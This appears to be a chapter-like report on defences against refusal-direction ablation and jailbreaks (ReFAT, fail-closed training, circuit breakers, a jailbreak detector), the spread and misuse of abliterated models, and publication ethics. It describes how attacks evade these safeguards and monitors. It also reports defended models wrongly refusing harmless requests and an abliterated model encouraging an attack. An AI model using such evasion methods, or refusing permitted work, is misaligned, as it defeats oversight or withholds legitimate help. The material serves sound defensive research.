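Finding the worst δ can take many runs of the model for every training example. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) ablated the refusal direction instead of searching for δ.

They based this shortcut on an analysis of four kinds of jailbreak in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Successful jailbreaks of all four kinds moved activations in roughly the opposite direction to refusal. When they restored activity along the refusal direction to its level without the jailbreak, the attacks mostly stopped working. Arditi and colleagues had observed a similar shift with one string in one small model, so this is much broader evidence that jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal direction.

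Yu and colleagues also compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions. The refusal direction was among the most damaging to refusal when it was taken from the last few layers. This is weaker evidence that ablation approximates the worst disturbance, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions rarely does much harm.

In refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), the researchers fine-tuned each model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They ablated the refusal direction during some of this training, so the model had to learn to refuse based on other signs of harm. They recalculated the direction every four steps because training changes how a model represents refusal. To keep the model from refusing everything, they included 5,000 harmless requests with helpful answers, plus 150 that were harmless but sounded dangerous. The finished model runs without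 ablation.

The table gives attack success rates before and after ReFAT, in per cent. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request until it works, and AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. The last column is the share of 100 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model refused.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written jailbreaks | Refusal direction ablated | Wrongly refused |
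|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.1 → 13.3 | 29.9 → 11.5 | 2.1 → 0.9 | 7.1 → 5.5 | 53.3 → 10.4 | 2.8 → 2.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.5 → 16.6 | 69.7 → 21.8 | 77.4 → 28.5 | 72.9 → 6.5 | 85.6 → 21.1 | 7.6 → 11.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 61.4 → 11.6 | 38.4 → 8.8 | 13.0 → 6.5 | 26.2 → 9.9 | 92.8 → 18.8 | 10.8 → 11.3 |

Ordinary refusal training on the same examples, without removing the direction, helped much less. In Gemma 7B, GCG still succeeded 54.7% of the time and ablation 44.2%.

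ReFAT's advantage over other adversarial training is smaller. Continuous adversarial training searches for harmful changes to the vectors that represent the input, without using the refusal direction. It reduced GCG's success to 14.9% in Gemma 7B, slightly worse than ReFAT, and to 11.8% in Llama 3 8B, slightly better. But each training step required 11 forward passes (runs of the model) and 11 backward passes (calculations of gradients), while ReFAT required 1.5 and 1. Against most prompt attacks, then, knowing the refusal direction mainly reduced the computation needed for training. This knowledge helped much more against ablation, which still succeeded 64.4% of the time in Gemma 7B after continuous adversarial training.

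The prompt attacks used default settings, and the study didn't include an attack designed to suppress the other signs of harm that the models had learned to use. Some of the jailbreaks that still worked led the model to answer in another language or in very informal English, which the harmless prompts used to calculate the refusal direction didn't cover well. There is also doubt about the results. Coalson and Hong (2026) left ReFAT out of the comparisons in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* because it had no official implementation and they couldn't reliably reproduce its reported results.

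### Several independent ways to refuse

Coalson and Hong argue that refusal in current models is fail-open, like an electric lock that opens when the power fails. A model may have several refusal directions, but if removing one is enough to stop it from refusing, the others aren't working as backups.

Their method trains a model in up to ten rounds. In each round, they find a direction that controls refusal in the current model and add it to a list. They then remove every direction on the list from the activations while training the model to refuse harmful requests, so it has to find a new way to refuse. To remove them all, they calculate a matrix Q, whose columns are unit vectors at right angles to one another that span the listed directions, and replace the activations h with

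h′ = h − QQᵀh

Suppose activations had three numbers and the list contained (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). These two directions span every vector whose third number is 0, so the columns of Q could be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Removing these directions would turn activations of (3, 2, 4) into (0, 0, 4), and the model would have to use the third number to decide whether to refuse. On harmless requests, the researchers remove nothing and train the model to keep its predictions close to the original model's.

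They tested five models with six kinds of jailbreak, and ran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR directly against each defended model. The table gives average attack success rates and the share of 50 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that each model refused, both as percentages.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Wrongly refused before | Wrongly refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
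| Llama 2 7B | 14.2 | 1.0 | 28 | 54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9 | 1.1 | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5 | 4.6 | 0 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5 | 1.1 | 6 | 4 |

Coalson and Hong report that the defended models complied with 88.5% of harmless requests on average. This figure gives equal weight to ordinary requests and ones that sound dangerous, so it obscures where most of the wrongful refusals occur. The defended models complied with about 97% of the ordinary requests but wrongly refused 20.4% of the dangerous-sounding ones, up from 7.6% before the training. A nurse asking about fatal doses or a programmer asking how to kill a process would be more likely than a typical user to notice the difference. The effect also varies by model. After training, the newer Granite 4.1 8B wrongly refused none of the dangerous-sounding requests, while the average attack success rate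 fell from 46.0% to 1.9%.

The defence was strong against the attack it was designed for. When the researchers removed all ten directions used in training from the finished Llama 3 8B at once, the attack success rate rose only from 0% to 1%. In a version trained with only the latest direction removed in each round, it rose to 97%. The researchers also calculated new refusal directions for the finished model, as an attacker with the weights could do. Ablating the difference between means had succeeded on 92% of requests in the original Llama 3 8B but on none in the defended one. Ablating a direction found by a gradient-based method still succeeded on 17%.

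Other attacks did better. One tries random variations of a request until it gets a harmful answer. With 7,200 variations per request, it succeeded on 14% of requests to the defended Llama 2 7B, compared with 98% for the original model and the 1.0% average in the table. Another attack supplies the opening words of the model's answer. The defence cut this attack's average success across all five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, but it still succeeded on 83.5% to 87.5% of requests to Llama 3 8B, the model with the best average in the table. Anyone running a private copy can write the opening words themselves, so on this evidence the defence would do little to protect a released Llama 3 8B.

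Coalson and Hong also compared their method with latent adversarial training, which searches for harmful disturbances to the activations and doesn't need a refusal direction. The average attack success rate was 1.64% with their method and 2.08% with latent adversarial training, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But their models complied with 88.5% of harmless requests, compared with 77.6% for latent adversarial training. So the refusal direction may help developers avoid needless refusals more than it helps them stop attacks.

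### Circuit breakers and their re-evaluation

A model trained to refuse in several ways can still produce harmful text if an attacker gets past all of them. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to interrupt the harmful answer itself. They trained a modified copy of the model to have very different activations from the original on harmful text and almost the same activations on harmless text. With h for the original activations and h′ for the new ones, the training minimises

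a × max(0, cos(h, h′)) on harmful text + b × |h − h′| on harmless text

Here cos is cosine similarity, the bars denote length, and a and b weight the two aims. If the original activations on a harmful passage are (3, 4), the first term falls to zero when the new ones are (4, −3), because the two vectors are at right angles. The model then no longer produces the activations that would have led to the harmful answer, and it tends to write incoherent text or refuse.

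For much of the harmful text, the researchers left out the request and kept only the answer, so the copy could learn to respond to what it was writing, whatever the prompt. They therefore expected the method to work against attacks they hadn't trained on.

They tested it with unmodified harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. The average success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama 3 8B, while scores on tests of general ability fell by less than 1%. Wrongful refusals on requests drawn from real conversations rose from 2.0% to 3.4% in Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% in Llama. The defence worked less well against kinds of harm that differed from the training examples. For instance, training only on cybercrime generalised less well than training on a broader category of illegal activities.

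One of the nine attacks optimised the vectors that represent the input, without having to turn them back into words. It succeeded on 15.7% of requests to the protected Mistral model and 9.6% to the protected Llama model. Schwinn and Geisler suspected these figures were too low, because an attack with so much freedom normally succeeds every time. They made three simple changes to the attack, without tuning it, and its success rate reached 100% on both models.

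Part of the increase came from judging 20 answers per request. Without that change, the success rates were 57.2% and 51.7%. But an attacker with a private copy can easily generate 20 answers, so the higher figure is the relevant one for open-weight models. The improved attack also succeeded on every request to three models without circuit breakers, so the defence gave no measurable protection against it.

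This result doesn't apply directly to closed models, because their users can send only text or images, not input vectors. Schwinn and Geisler also mention early findings by others that hand-written jailbreaks could get past circuit breakers, but give no success rates. Their evaluation therefore overturns the claim that circuit breakers are robust against attackers who have the weights, but doesn't show how well they protect against ordinary prompts.

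### A rebuilt jailbreak detector

Tests of monitors can be misleading for the same reason. Zou and colleagues found that a linear probe reduced the average attack success rate in Mistral 7B from 80.6% to 19.0%, but they point out that the attacks weren't designed to fool it. Informed attackers have evaded several detectors that read activations, including JBShield, which had stopped every attack in some earlier tests.

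In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) built a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). They had noticed that jailbreak prompts could produce a pattern of activity along the refusal direction unlike that of either harmless requests or plainly worded harmful ones. RTV measures the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activations at three layers for each of the last five tokens, giving 15 numbers per prompt.

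The researchers calculated the average and spread of these numbers for 100 harmless prompts and, separately, for 100 harmful ones. RTV then measures how far a new prompt is from each group using the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f contains the prompt's 15 numbers, μ contains the group's averages, and Σ is the group's covariance matrix, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. If the numbers vary independently, the distance is ordinary distance with each number measured in standard deviations. A prompt 3 standard deviations from average on one number, 2 on another and average on the rest would then have a distance of √(9 + 4), or about 3.6.

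RTV flags a prompt if it is too far from both groups, so it lets plainly worded harmful requests through and leaves the model to refuse them. Developers can set it up without examples of jailbreaks, whereas JBShield needed examples of each kind it was supposed to detect.

At a false alarm rate of about 5% on normal prompts, RTV detected all 164 prompts from the attack that had defeated JBShield. At a rate of 1%, it detected 133 (81.1%). It also detected every example of five of the nine established kinds of jailbreak. But it caught only 72% of AutoDAN prompts and 58% of PAIR prompts, while JBShield had caught 97% and 77%. Prompts written by a language model to sound natural produce activations close to those of harmless requests, so they are hard for RTV to recognise as unusual.

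Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV themselves, giving the attacker full knowledge of the model and the detector. Their best attack got a harmful answer past the detector in 7% of cases, and it took about 13 times as many optimisation steps as the attack on JBShield. They suggest that the attacker's two aims conflict, because suppressing refusal pushes the activations away from the harmless pattern that would avoid detection.

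This is a better test than most detectors receive, but it has limits. RTV's designers may have missed an attack that someone else would find, and they tested only Llama 3 8B. They also considered only attacks that add text to a request, each limited to 600 steps. An attacker might instead write natural-sounding prompts in the style of PAIR, which RTV already misses fairly often.

The false alarms would also be a problem in practice. At a rate of 5%, RTV would flag about 50,000 of every million harmless requests, which is too many to refuse. But 5% is close to the share of traffic that Anthropic's probe passed to a second classifier, so a detector like RTV could serve as the first stage of a larger system.

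### Closed models can change their defences

The attacker in Derya and Sunar's test could read the model's activations, calculate gradients and inspect the detector's settings. A user of a closed model can do none of this, so some adaptive attacks that work in research would be much harder against a commercial service. But an attacker can still rewrite prompts by trial and error, which requires only the model's answers.

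A closed model's developer can also quickly retrain a linear probe on a newly discovered jailbreak, without changing the model itself. A probe on one layer of a model with 4,096 dimensions has only 4,097 learned numbers, including the constant. A monitor that attackers can eventually defeat may still be useful if the developer notices and repairs failures quickly, and if each new attack takes longer to find than to fix. But the developer needs another way to detect the attacks that the monitor misses.

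Once the weights are released, attackers can leave out a monitor such as RTV. ReFAT, fail-closed training and circuit breakers are built into the weights, but attackers can change the weights too. The main tests of these three methods used attacks on prompts, answers, activations or individual neurons, and none of those attacks retrained the model, even though fine-tuning was already known to undo safety training cheaply.

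These defences may not survive fine-tuning by an attacker. A little fine-tuning undid the abliteration-resistant safety training mentioned earlier. All three defences also leave most of the model's knowledge in place, so the attacker may only need to make it accessible again.

Blocking directional ablation could still have some value. If attackers had to fine-tune instead, less skilled ones might end up with a less capable model, as in Halloran's comparison.

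### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer who plans to release a model's weights could instead filter its training data, discarding documents that teach something dangerous, such as how to make a pathogen more transmissible. Filtering tries to keep the model from learning this material, whereas the other defences try to keep it from outputting what it has learned. An attacker would therefore gain little by removing a filtered model's refusals.

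Filtering should also make fine-tuning attacks harder. To teach a filtered model a missing subject, an attacker would have to find suitable documents and train on them for longer than it takes to undo refusal training. Someone with the expertise to choose those documents may need the model's help less.

If a filter catches 99% of the 10,000 dangerous documents in a collection, the model still trains on the other 100. A stricter filter would catch more but also remove useful science, and a model trained on less material about pathogens is less helpful to people developing vaccines. A capable model might also work out some of the missing material from general knowledge, or read it in documents that a user supplies or a search tool retrieves.

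Filtering training data suits some harms better than others. Writing abusive messages requires no specialised knowledge that a developer could remove. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge about vulnerabilities, so a filtered model would be less useful to both. Developers also have to filter before training, so mistakes are expensive to correct and filtering can't protect models that are already public. Editing methods such as PISCES can remove a subject after training, but they may leave some of the capability behind.

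Filtering doesn't require understanding a model's internals. If it turns out to be the best protection for released weights, that would support the view that interpretability changes little in this setting. Interpretability could still help check the result, for example by testing whether a model's activations contain information about the filtered subject.

### What a convincing test would include

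A test of a defence should give testers the same access that a real attacker would have. For a closed model, testers who know how the defence works should be able to try many prompts and see the answers. The developer should be able to update the monitor during the test, so that researchers can measure how long each new jailbreak keeps working. For an open-weight model, testers should have the weights and be free to edit or retrain them.

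Researchers testing a defence against retraining should compare the defended model with the undefended one. If 100 examples are enough to remove most refusals from the original model, a defence that raises the number to 120 has achieved almost nothing, but one that raises it to 100,000 would make many attackers give up. Researchers should also measure how capable the model remains after the attack, since an attack that leaves it unable to answer difficult questions is less dangerous.

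Testers should design new attacks for the defence, and at least some of them should have no stake in its success. Schwinn and Geisler needed only three simple changes to overturn a result that the designers of circuit breakers had reported in good faith. Their work also suggests that if an attack with almost unlimited freedom fails, researchers should suspect a fault in the attack before they credit the defence.

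Researchers should report how attack success grows with effort, because a single rate doesn't show how much further attempts would help. Attacks on the defended Llama 2 7B had a success rate of 8.4% after 1,200 random variations of each request and 14.0% after 7,200. The curve was flattening by then, which is more reassuring than either number alone. Researchers should also report wrongful refusals separately for ordinary requests and for harmless ones that sound dangerous, since an average can hide a high refusal rate for one of the two.

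The test also needs a comparison defence that doesn't use interpretability, held to the same limit on wrongful refusals. Coalson and Hong came close by including latent adversarial training, but the two methods differed in how many harmless requests they refused. Adjusting both to refuse the same number of harmless requests would show whether knowing the refusal direction makes a model harder to attack or only reduces the work of defending it.

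## How far refusal removal has spread, and what it has been used for

The refusal direction is the best-documented case of people outside research using an interpretability result. Arditi and colleagues described it in 2024, and others soon began uploading abliterated models to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Their number has grown quickly, but there is much less evidence about who uses them and what for.

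### How many edited models there are

According to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report on WXXI News from May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2024 study, gave a figure of more than 2,000 at some point in between. NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, put the number at more than 5,000 in September 2026. Both 2026 figures are minimums and may come from different ways of counting, so the lower September figure doesn't mean that the number fell.

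Two studies counted more broadly. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, traced how models on Hugging Face derive from one another and from training datasets, and used these links to identify models without effective safeguards. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched model names and descriptions for terms such as "uncensored" and "abliterated".

| Date | Source | What was counted | Number |
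|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | WXXI News | Abliterated models | about 600 |
| March 2025 | Lin and colleagues | Abliterated models, with compressed copies counted separately | 548 |
| March 2025 | Lin and colleagues | Uncensored models of every kind | 11,598 |
| September 2025 | Sokhansanj | Repositories that appear to hold models with weakened safeguards | 8,608 |
| May 2026 | WXXI News | Abliterated models | over 6,000 |
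| September 2026 | NCITE | Abliterated models | more than 5,000 |

Many entries are near-duplicates. About three quarters of the models that Lin and colleagues found were compressed copies, which store the weights less precisely so that the model can run on an ordinary computer. If one person edits a model and others upload eight compressed versions, a search may return nine models for a single edit. The broad counts also include models that no one had to edit. The most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, was the base version of Mistral 7B, which never had safeguards to remove.

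Downloads are a poor measure of use. The repositories in Sokhansanj's study had 43.1 million downloads in total, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Hugging Face doesn't publish how many people made these downloads. One person may download a model every day to run it on a new cloud machine, and a model downloaded once can be used for years and copied to other people.

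WXXI News reports, without giving figures, that NCITE has also found more abliterated models on Hugging Face than models altered by other methods. The centre has published a brief on "censored, uncensored, and abliterated" models, which it mentions in its account of a demonstration to Congress (NCITE, 2026). A year earlier, Lin and colleagues found almost three times as many trained or fine-tuned models (1,620) as abliterated ones. Abliteration may have overtaken fine-tuning since then, but the comparison depends on how NCITE treated compressed copies.

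Most of the altered models comply more often. Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful prompts to 12 abliterated models and to the models they came from. The share of answers without a refusal phrase was 12.5% for the originals and 68.0% for the abliterated versions. For 12 trained or fine-tuned models, the share was 77.6%, compared with 20.6% for their originals. On this evidence, many abliterated models still refuse some requests, although NCITE describes them as having no guardrails.

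### Easier tools and a paid service

Early users of abliteration had to choose which direction to remove and where to remove it, or adapt someone else's code. By March 2025, Lin and colleagues had found six public scripts for abliteration. Newer tools choose the direction and location automatically. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the work once required a senior data scientist, but that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. The law firm Akerman describes a *Financial Times* test in which a journalist removed Llama 3.3's safeguards in under ten minutes without specialist hardware.

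In *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, Orr (2026) reports using one of these tools on six models. The edited versions complied with 96% to 100% of 110 dangerous requests, though the test did not measure whether their answers would have worked. Orr concludes that the strength of a model's safety training made no difference, but Young tested other models and found that resistance varied with the model and the method. Orr is chief technology officer of Alice, a company that sells protection against this kind of risk.

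The tool was almost unknown in October 2025. By April 2026, 17,800 people had bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub, most of them since February. Bookmarks show interest in the tool but not how many people used it to edit a model.

Customers can now also pay for access to an edited model without running it themselves. The start-up Abliteration.ai had announced its service on the product-launch site Product Hunt by January 2026. At the end of August it released a model based on GLM-5.3, a recent open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, the company found the mechanism behind the model's refusals and removed it by orthogonalization, the kind of permanent edit that Arditi and colleagues had described. The company claims that the model's other abilities "carry over unchanged", but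 Young found that edited models can lose capability in ways that common checks miss.

A paid service gives people access to the largest open models, which they couldn't run at home, but the company running it can set limits. Abliteration.ai told Gizmodo that its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, customers can also apply their own moderation, and the company is working on preventing violence. But the company has no robust identity checks, and it promised in its launch post not to keep prompts or answers, so investigators might find little evidence after an attack.

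### Documented misuse

Lin and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence of misuse. They found 52 web applications that ran on uncensored open models, and another 229 applications on GitHub. These mostly offered uncensored chat and sexual role-play, some of it involving children, but others helped with hacking or wrote malicious code. They also found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced users were teaching newcomers to build cheap alternatives to criminal chatbots.

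Little of this misuse can be traced to interpretability. The study groups abliterated models with fine-tuned ones and with models that were never trained to refuse. One model of the last kind, GPT-J, reportedly powered the criminal chatbot WormGPT. GPT-J had been on Hugging Face since March 2022, two years before anyone published a refusal direction.

Developers' descriptions of their models suggest that sexual content is a much more common purpose than cyberattacks. Lin and colleagues found 3,446 models described as suitable for explicit role-play and 413 for offensive cybersecurity. These figures count models by their stated purpose, which may differ from how people use them.

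Deaths are harder to connect to altered models. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) of Tech Against Terrorism cites the organisation's database of more than 30 plots or attacks in which people used AI as an operational assistant. They involved at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. Hadley doesn't say how many of the attackers used a model without refusals, and some may not have needed one. The suspect in a shooting at Florida State University, for example, allegedly discussed his plans with ChatGPT.

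Hadley also reports a test of 27 models on requests related to terrorism. Two models that had lost their safety training complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. But across the whole test, only 57% of answers were full refusals. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the stated purpose changed from causing harm to doing research. An attacker can therefore sometimes get help from an unaltered model by lying about the purpose.

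### Anecdotes and demonstrations

According to the NPR report, the nonprofit Counter Extremism Project found a message in a pro-ISIS chat room from someone who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. The report doesn't identify the model or confirm the claim. It also describes a cybercrime forum where one user asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended an automatic abliteration tool. This case is more directly relevant to interpretability, although it's unclear whether the user who asked took the advice or defrauded anyone.

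Demonstrations have received more attention than either case. On 22 April 2026, NCITE let members of the US House of Representatives question altered models at a closed session. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) reproduces Politico's account. In NCITE's research, a model with its safeguards intact refused to plan an attack on a public celebration, while an abliterated model gave step-by-step instructions. Committee chairman Andrew Garbarino asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

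These sessions show that such models exist and will answer, but not that the answers are accurate, that they go beyond what a web search would find, or that terrorists use them. Andy Ogles, another member of the committee, said the software was available on "kind of the black market", but WNYC's version of the NPR report notes that Hugging Face and GitHub aren't black markets.

At another demonstration, on 1 September, a congressional staffer asked a model whether to carry out the attack it had just planned, and it answered yes. Samuel Hunter, one of the project's leaders, worries more about this encouragement than about the information the model provides, especially for people who have no one else to talk to. Tests that only count refusals wouldn't measure that risk.

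Specialists disagree about how much AI changes terrorism. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, argue that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but adds only moderately to the threat from more likely uses, such as propaganda and planning, although small gains can add up. Hadley accepts much of the sceptics' case, including that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and available. He argues that this preference is a reason to worry about abliterated models, because they have all three qualities and nobody can monitor a private copy.

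### Legitimate uses and the argument over control

People also remove refusals for lawful reasons. A security team may need a model to write a realistic phishing email or attack a test system, which a standard model might refuse. Abliteration.ai says it wants defenders to be able to model attackers and move quickly. According to SC Media, some cybersecurity firms find models with refusals removed valuable for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. Hunter suggests that law enforcement could use them to simulate terrorist attacks, and Schwartz says they can help catch criminals.

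Ordinary users also complain about refusals. After Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers said it refused harmless questions about biology and cybersecurity. An abliterated model avoids this problem, but because abliteration weakens refusals in general, someone who only wants answers about medicine or computer security also gets a model that is more likely to help build a bomb.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular abliteration tool, objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable. He compares AI to a search engine, which criminals can use like any other tool, and told NPR that letting only the powerful have unrestricted models would "lock in power structure forever". His concern about concentrated power is reasonable, particularly where models refuse to discuss politics or other contested subjects. It is a weaker argument for removing refusals to help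 with mass-casualty weapons, which many people outside those companies would also want. Models could give users more choice about contested subjects and still refuse to help with such weapons, but general abliteration doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of refusal.

### Whether publication caused the spread

The 2024 study clearly contributed to the number of abliterated models, since their makers use the method it introduced. It is much less clear that the study increased the number of people who have a model without refusals.

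Uncensored models were spreading before anyone published the refusal direction. Lin and colleagues date the rise to April 2023, when 42 new ones appeared on Hugging Face. The monthly figure had reached 872 by March 2025. Sokhansanj found the fastest growth in the second half of 2024, soon after the refusal direction was published, so publication may have contributed. But he also found that growth tended to jump after companies released major open models, so the supply of new models to edit could explain much of the increase. Interest in automatic tools for removing refusal rose sharply only in 2026, so much of the recent growth may be due more to the people who made the method easy to use than to the original discovery.

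Fine-tuning was already cheap, so some people would have used it to remove refusals if abliteration had not existed. If, for example, they would have fine-tuned 5,000 of the 6,000 models listed in May 2026, abliteration added 1,000 models. If they would have fine-tuned only 500, it added 5,500. The published counts don't show which figure is closer to the truth, and even 5,500 extra models would matter little if the people who downloaded them could have found others just as good.

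The harm is equally uncertain. Open-weight models can run offline, where neither their developers nor Hugging Face can see what people ask them. Investigators could learn more by recording which model a suspect used and any changes made to it. A database of these records would at least show whether abliterated models appear in real attacks, and how often fine-tuned or unaltered models served the same purpose.

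### What hosts and legislators can do

Hugging Face doesn't check models for missing safeguards before people publish them, and acts mainly when users report a problem. Lin and colleagues found that only 16.5% of the uncensored models they identified carried the site's warning that a model is not suitable for all audiences. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that hosts can restrict models trained specifically for harmful purposes. This is hard to apply to an abliterated model, which is usually a general assistant that no longer refuses requests.

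A hosting site that wanted to limit uncensored models could concentrate on a few accounts, since 20 of the 1,303 accounts in Sokhansanj's data were responsible for 85.8% of recorded downloads. But a third of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues found on Hugging Face had already spread to five other platforms, and Weidmann is preparing to keep his tool available if the major sites remove abliterated models.

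Companies that run models with refusal removed for customers have more options. They could check customers' identities, which would deter some criminals and help investigators, though a company can't tell from a name what someone intends to do. They could also use classifiers to block requests about weapons while still allowing security testing. A probe might work as the classifier, since a model that no longer refuses may still represent a request as harmful. Hadley proposes that companies that rent out access to models investigate customers who run ones with refusal removed at scale.

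He also wants developers to try removing their own models' safeguards before releasing the weights, and to publish the results. If the attempt succeeds and the model is highly capable, he says, it may be right to restrict the release or cancel it. Hadley supports open models, but he thinks the safeguards of every open-weight model can probably be removed. Applied strictly, his proposal could therefore prevent the release of the most capable open models.

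US federal measures have mostly focused on the companies that develop leading models. A House bill described in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order top AI companies to slow or shut down dangerous systems, but companies could not do this to copies that people had already downloaded. In August 2026, the Trump administration introduced voluntary safety checks for new models from the largest US developers, but exempted open-source models. Abliteration.ai, a commercial service based in California, is easier to regulate than a downloaded file. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called it "alarming" that American companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

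## Should attack methods built on interpretability be published?

Hosting sites and legislators can respond to an attack method only after people have started using it, but the researchers who discover it can decide earlier whether and how to share it. They can publish everything, leave out the parts that are easiest to misuse, tell only the people who could fix the weakness, or keep the finding to themselves.

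### The case for publishing

Interpretability findings are often incomplete, and researchers can't correct work they haven't seen. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study showed that both were partly correct, but their methods were too inconsistent to compare. Barez and colleagues describe one such sequence in neural networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team explained the algorithm the networks had learned, a second argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third found a broader account that covered both. Other researchers also checked the refusal direction after it was published, and found that refusal can depend on several directions.

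Publication can also lead to better safeguards. ReFAT and fail-closed training both rely on refusal directions. Neel Nanda, who supervised the original project, lists a Meta paper on guarding against ablation among his favourite follow-ups. Developers also have more reason to fix a weakness when outsiders can demonstrate it.

Published attacks can also inform decisions about releasing weights. A company that believes refusal training will prevent misuse might release a model it would otherwise keep closed. In their first post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Arditi and colleagues said they were publishing partly to inform such decisions, and that they also hoped to motivate more robust safety training.

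Keeping a method secret achieves little if someone else is about to find it. In the discussion under the post, Andy Zou, whose group had found harmfulness directions in Vicuna 13B, pointed out that the group's public code already included a demonstration of jailbreaking a model with such a direction. The team behind the post replied that they hadn't known about the demonstration, and that it covered one prompt on one model. They had tried subtracting the direction, but couldn't consistently remove refusal while keeping the model's text coherent. Ablation was therefore an advance, but several groups were working on similar ideas, so someone else would probably have found it soon.

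### The case against publishing

An attack that experts can already carry out may still be new to people with less skill. A written description helps those who can program, and working code helps many others. The same code lets sceptics check the result and attackers use it. Arditi and colleagues linked to a demonstration notebook in their first post, in April 2024, and released their code with the full paper, *Refusal in Language Models* (2024), in June. Some readers needed the help, including one who asked for advice after getting the method to work on only some prompts with Llama 3.

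Publication also can't be undone. In their 2023 essay *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan note that even if researchers could delete every copy of a finding, someone might remember the method and rebuild it. Nobody can recall or patch downloaded weights, so a published attack keeps working on every downloaded copy of a vulnerable model. It may also work on more capable models that don't exist yet, which makes the harm hard to estimate before publication.

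Publishing an attack method can't be undone, so a researcher who expects to learn something that could change the decision has good reason to wait. This doesn't justify waiting indefinitely, because defenders may need the information too.

### What attackers and defenders gain

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a framework for judging whether publishing a finding would do more to cause misuse or to prevent it. The framework leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so a finding that helps attackers more than defenders might still be worth publishing.

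On the attackers' side, the framework starts with counterfactual possession, which means that attackers would have the knowledge even without the publication. They might discover it independently and share it with one another. They might also get it from another research group's paper, but Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore that possibility, because if every group published on the grounds that another group was going to, no one would ever hold anything back. They suggest researchers instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

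They would also exclude the argument that a paper adds only a little to what others have published. Suppose a beginner needs 100 hours to remove a model's refusals, and each of ten papers cuts the remaining time by a fifth. Each author could truthfully say that their paper made only a small difference, but together the ten papers would cut the time to about 11 hours.

The attackers' gains also depend on their capacity to absorb and apply the finding:

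- **Receptiveness:** whether attackers will come across the research and understand it, which depends partly on how the researchers present it.
- **Sufficiency:** whether the publication contains everything an attack needs, or attackers would still have to supply money, equipment or expertise.
- **Transferability:** whether attackers can turn knowledge meant for defence into an attack, for example by using the design of a detector to avoid it.

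Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to have discovered it, a range of skill that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The zone differs for each part of a publication. A deep scientific insight helps even experts who could not quite have reached it themselves, while code mainly helps people who could not have written it from the paper.

Counterfactual possession and the capacity to apply a finding also matter for defenders. A warning helps them little if they already know about the problem, and an insight helps them less if they would soon have had it themselves. The framework adds three factors that apply only to defence: how many more people would work on a solution after the disclosure, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it would be to spread that solution to everyone who needs it. Whether an effective solution exists depends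 on whether the weakness is superficial or fundamental, whether defenders can detect the attack, and whether the attack would overwhelm any defence. Spreading a solution is easier for a website, whose owner can change the code centrally, than for the locks in millions of buildings, which many people would have to replace.

The more harm a flaw could cause, the more damage publishing it could do or prevent. A flaw in Facebook, for example, matters more than the same flaw in a small website.

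### Why software norms may not fit AI

Computer security researchers usually publish the flaws they find, often after giving the software's maker time to fix them, a practice known as "responsible disclosure". OpenAI borrowed this practice in February 2019, when it called its staged release of the language model GPT-2 an experiment in responsible disclosure. It held back the largest versions at first because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews.

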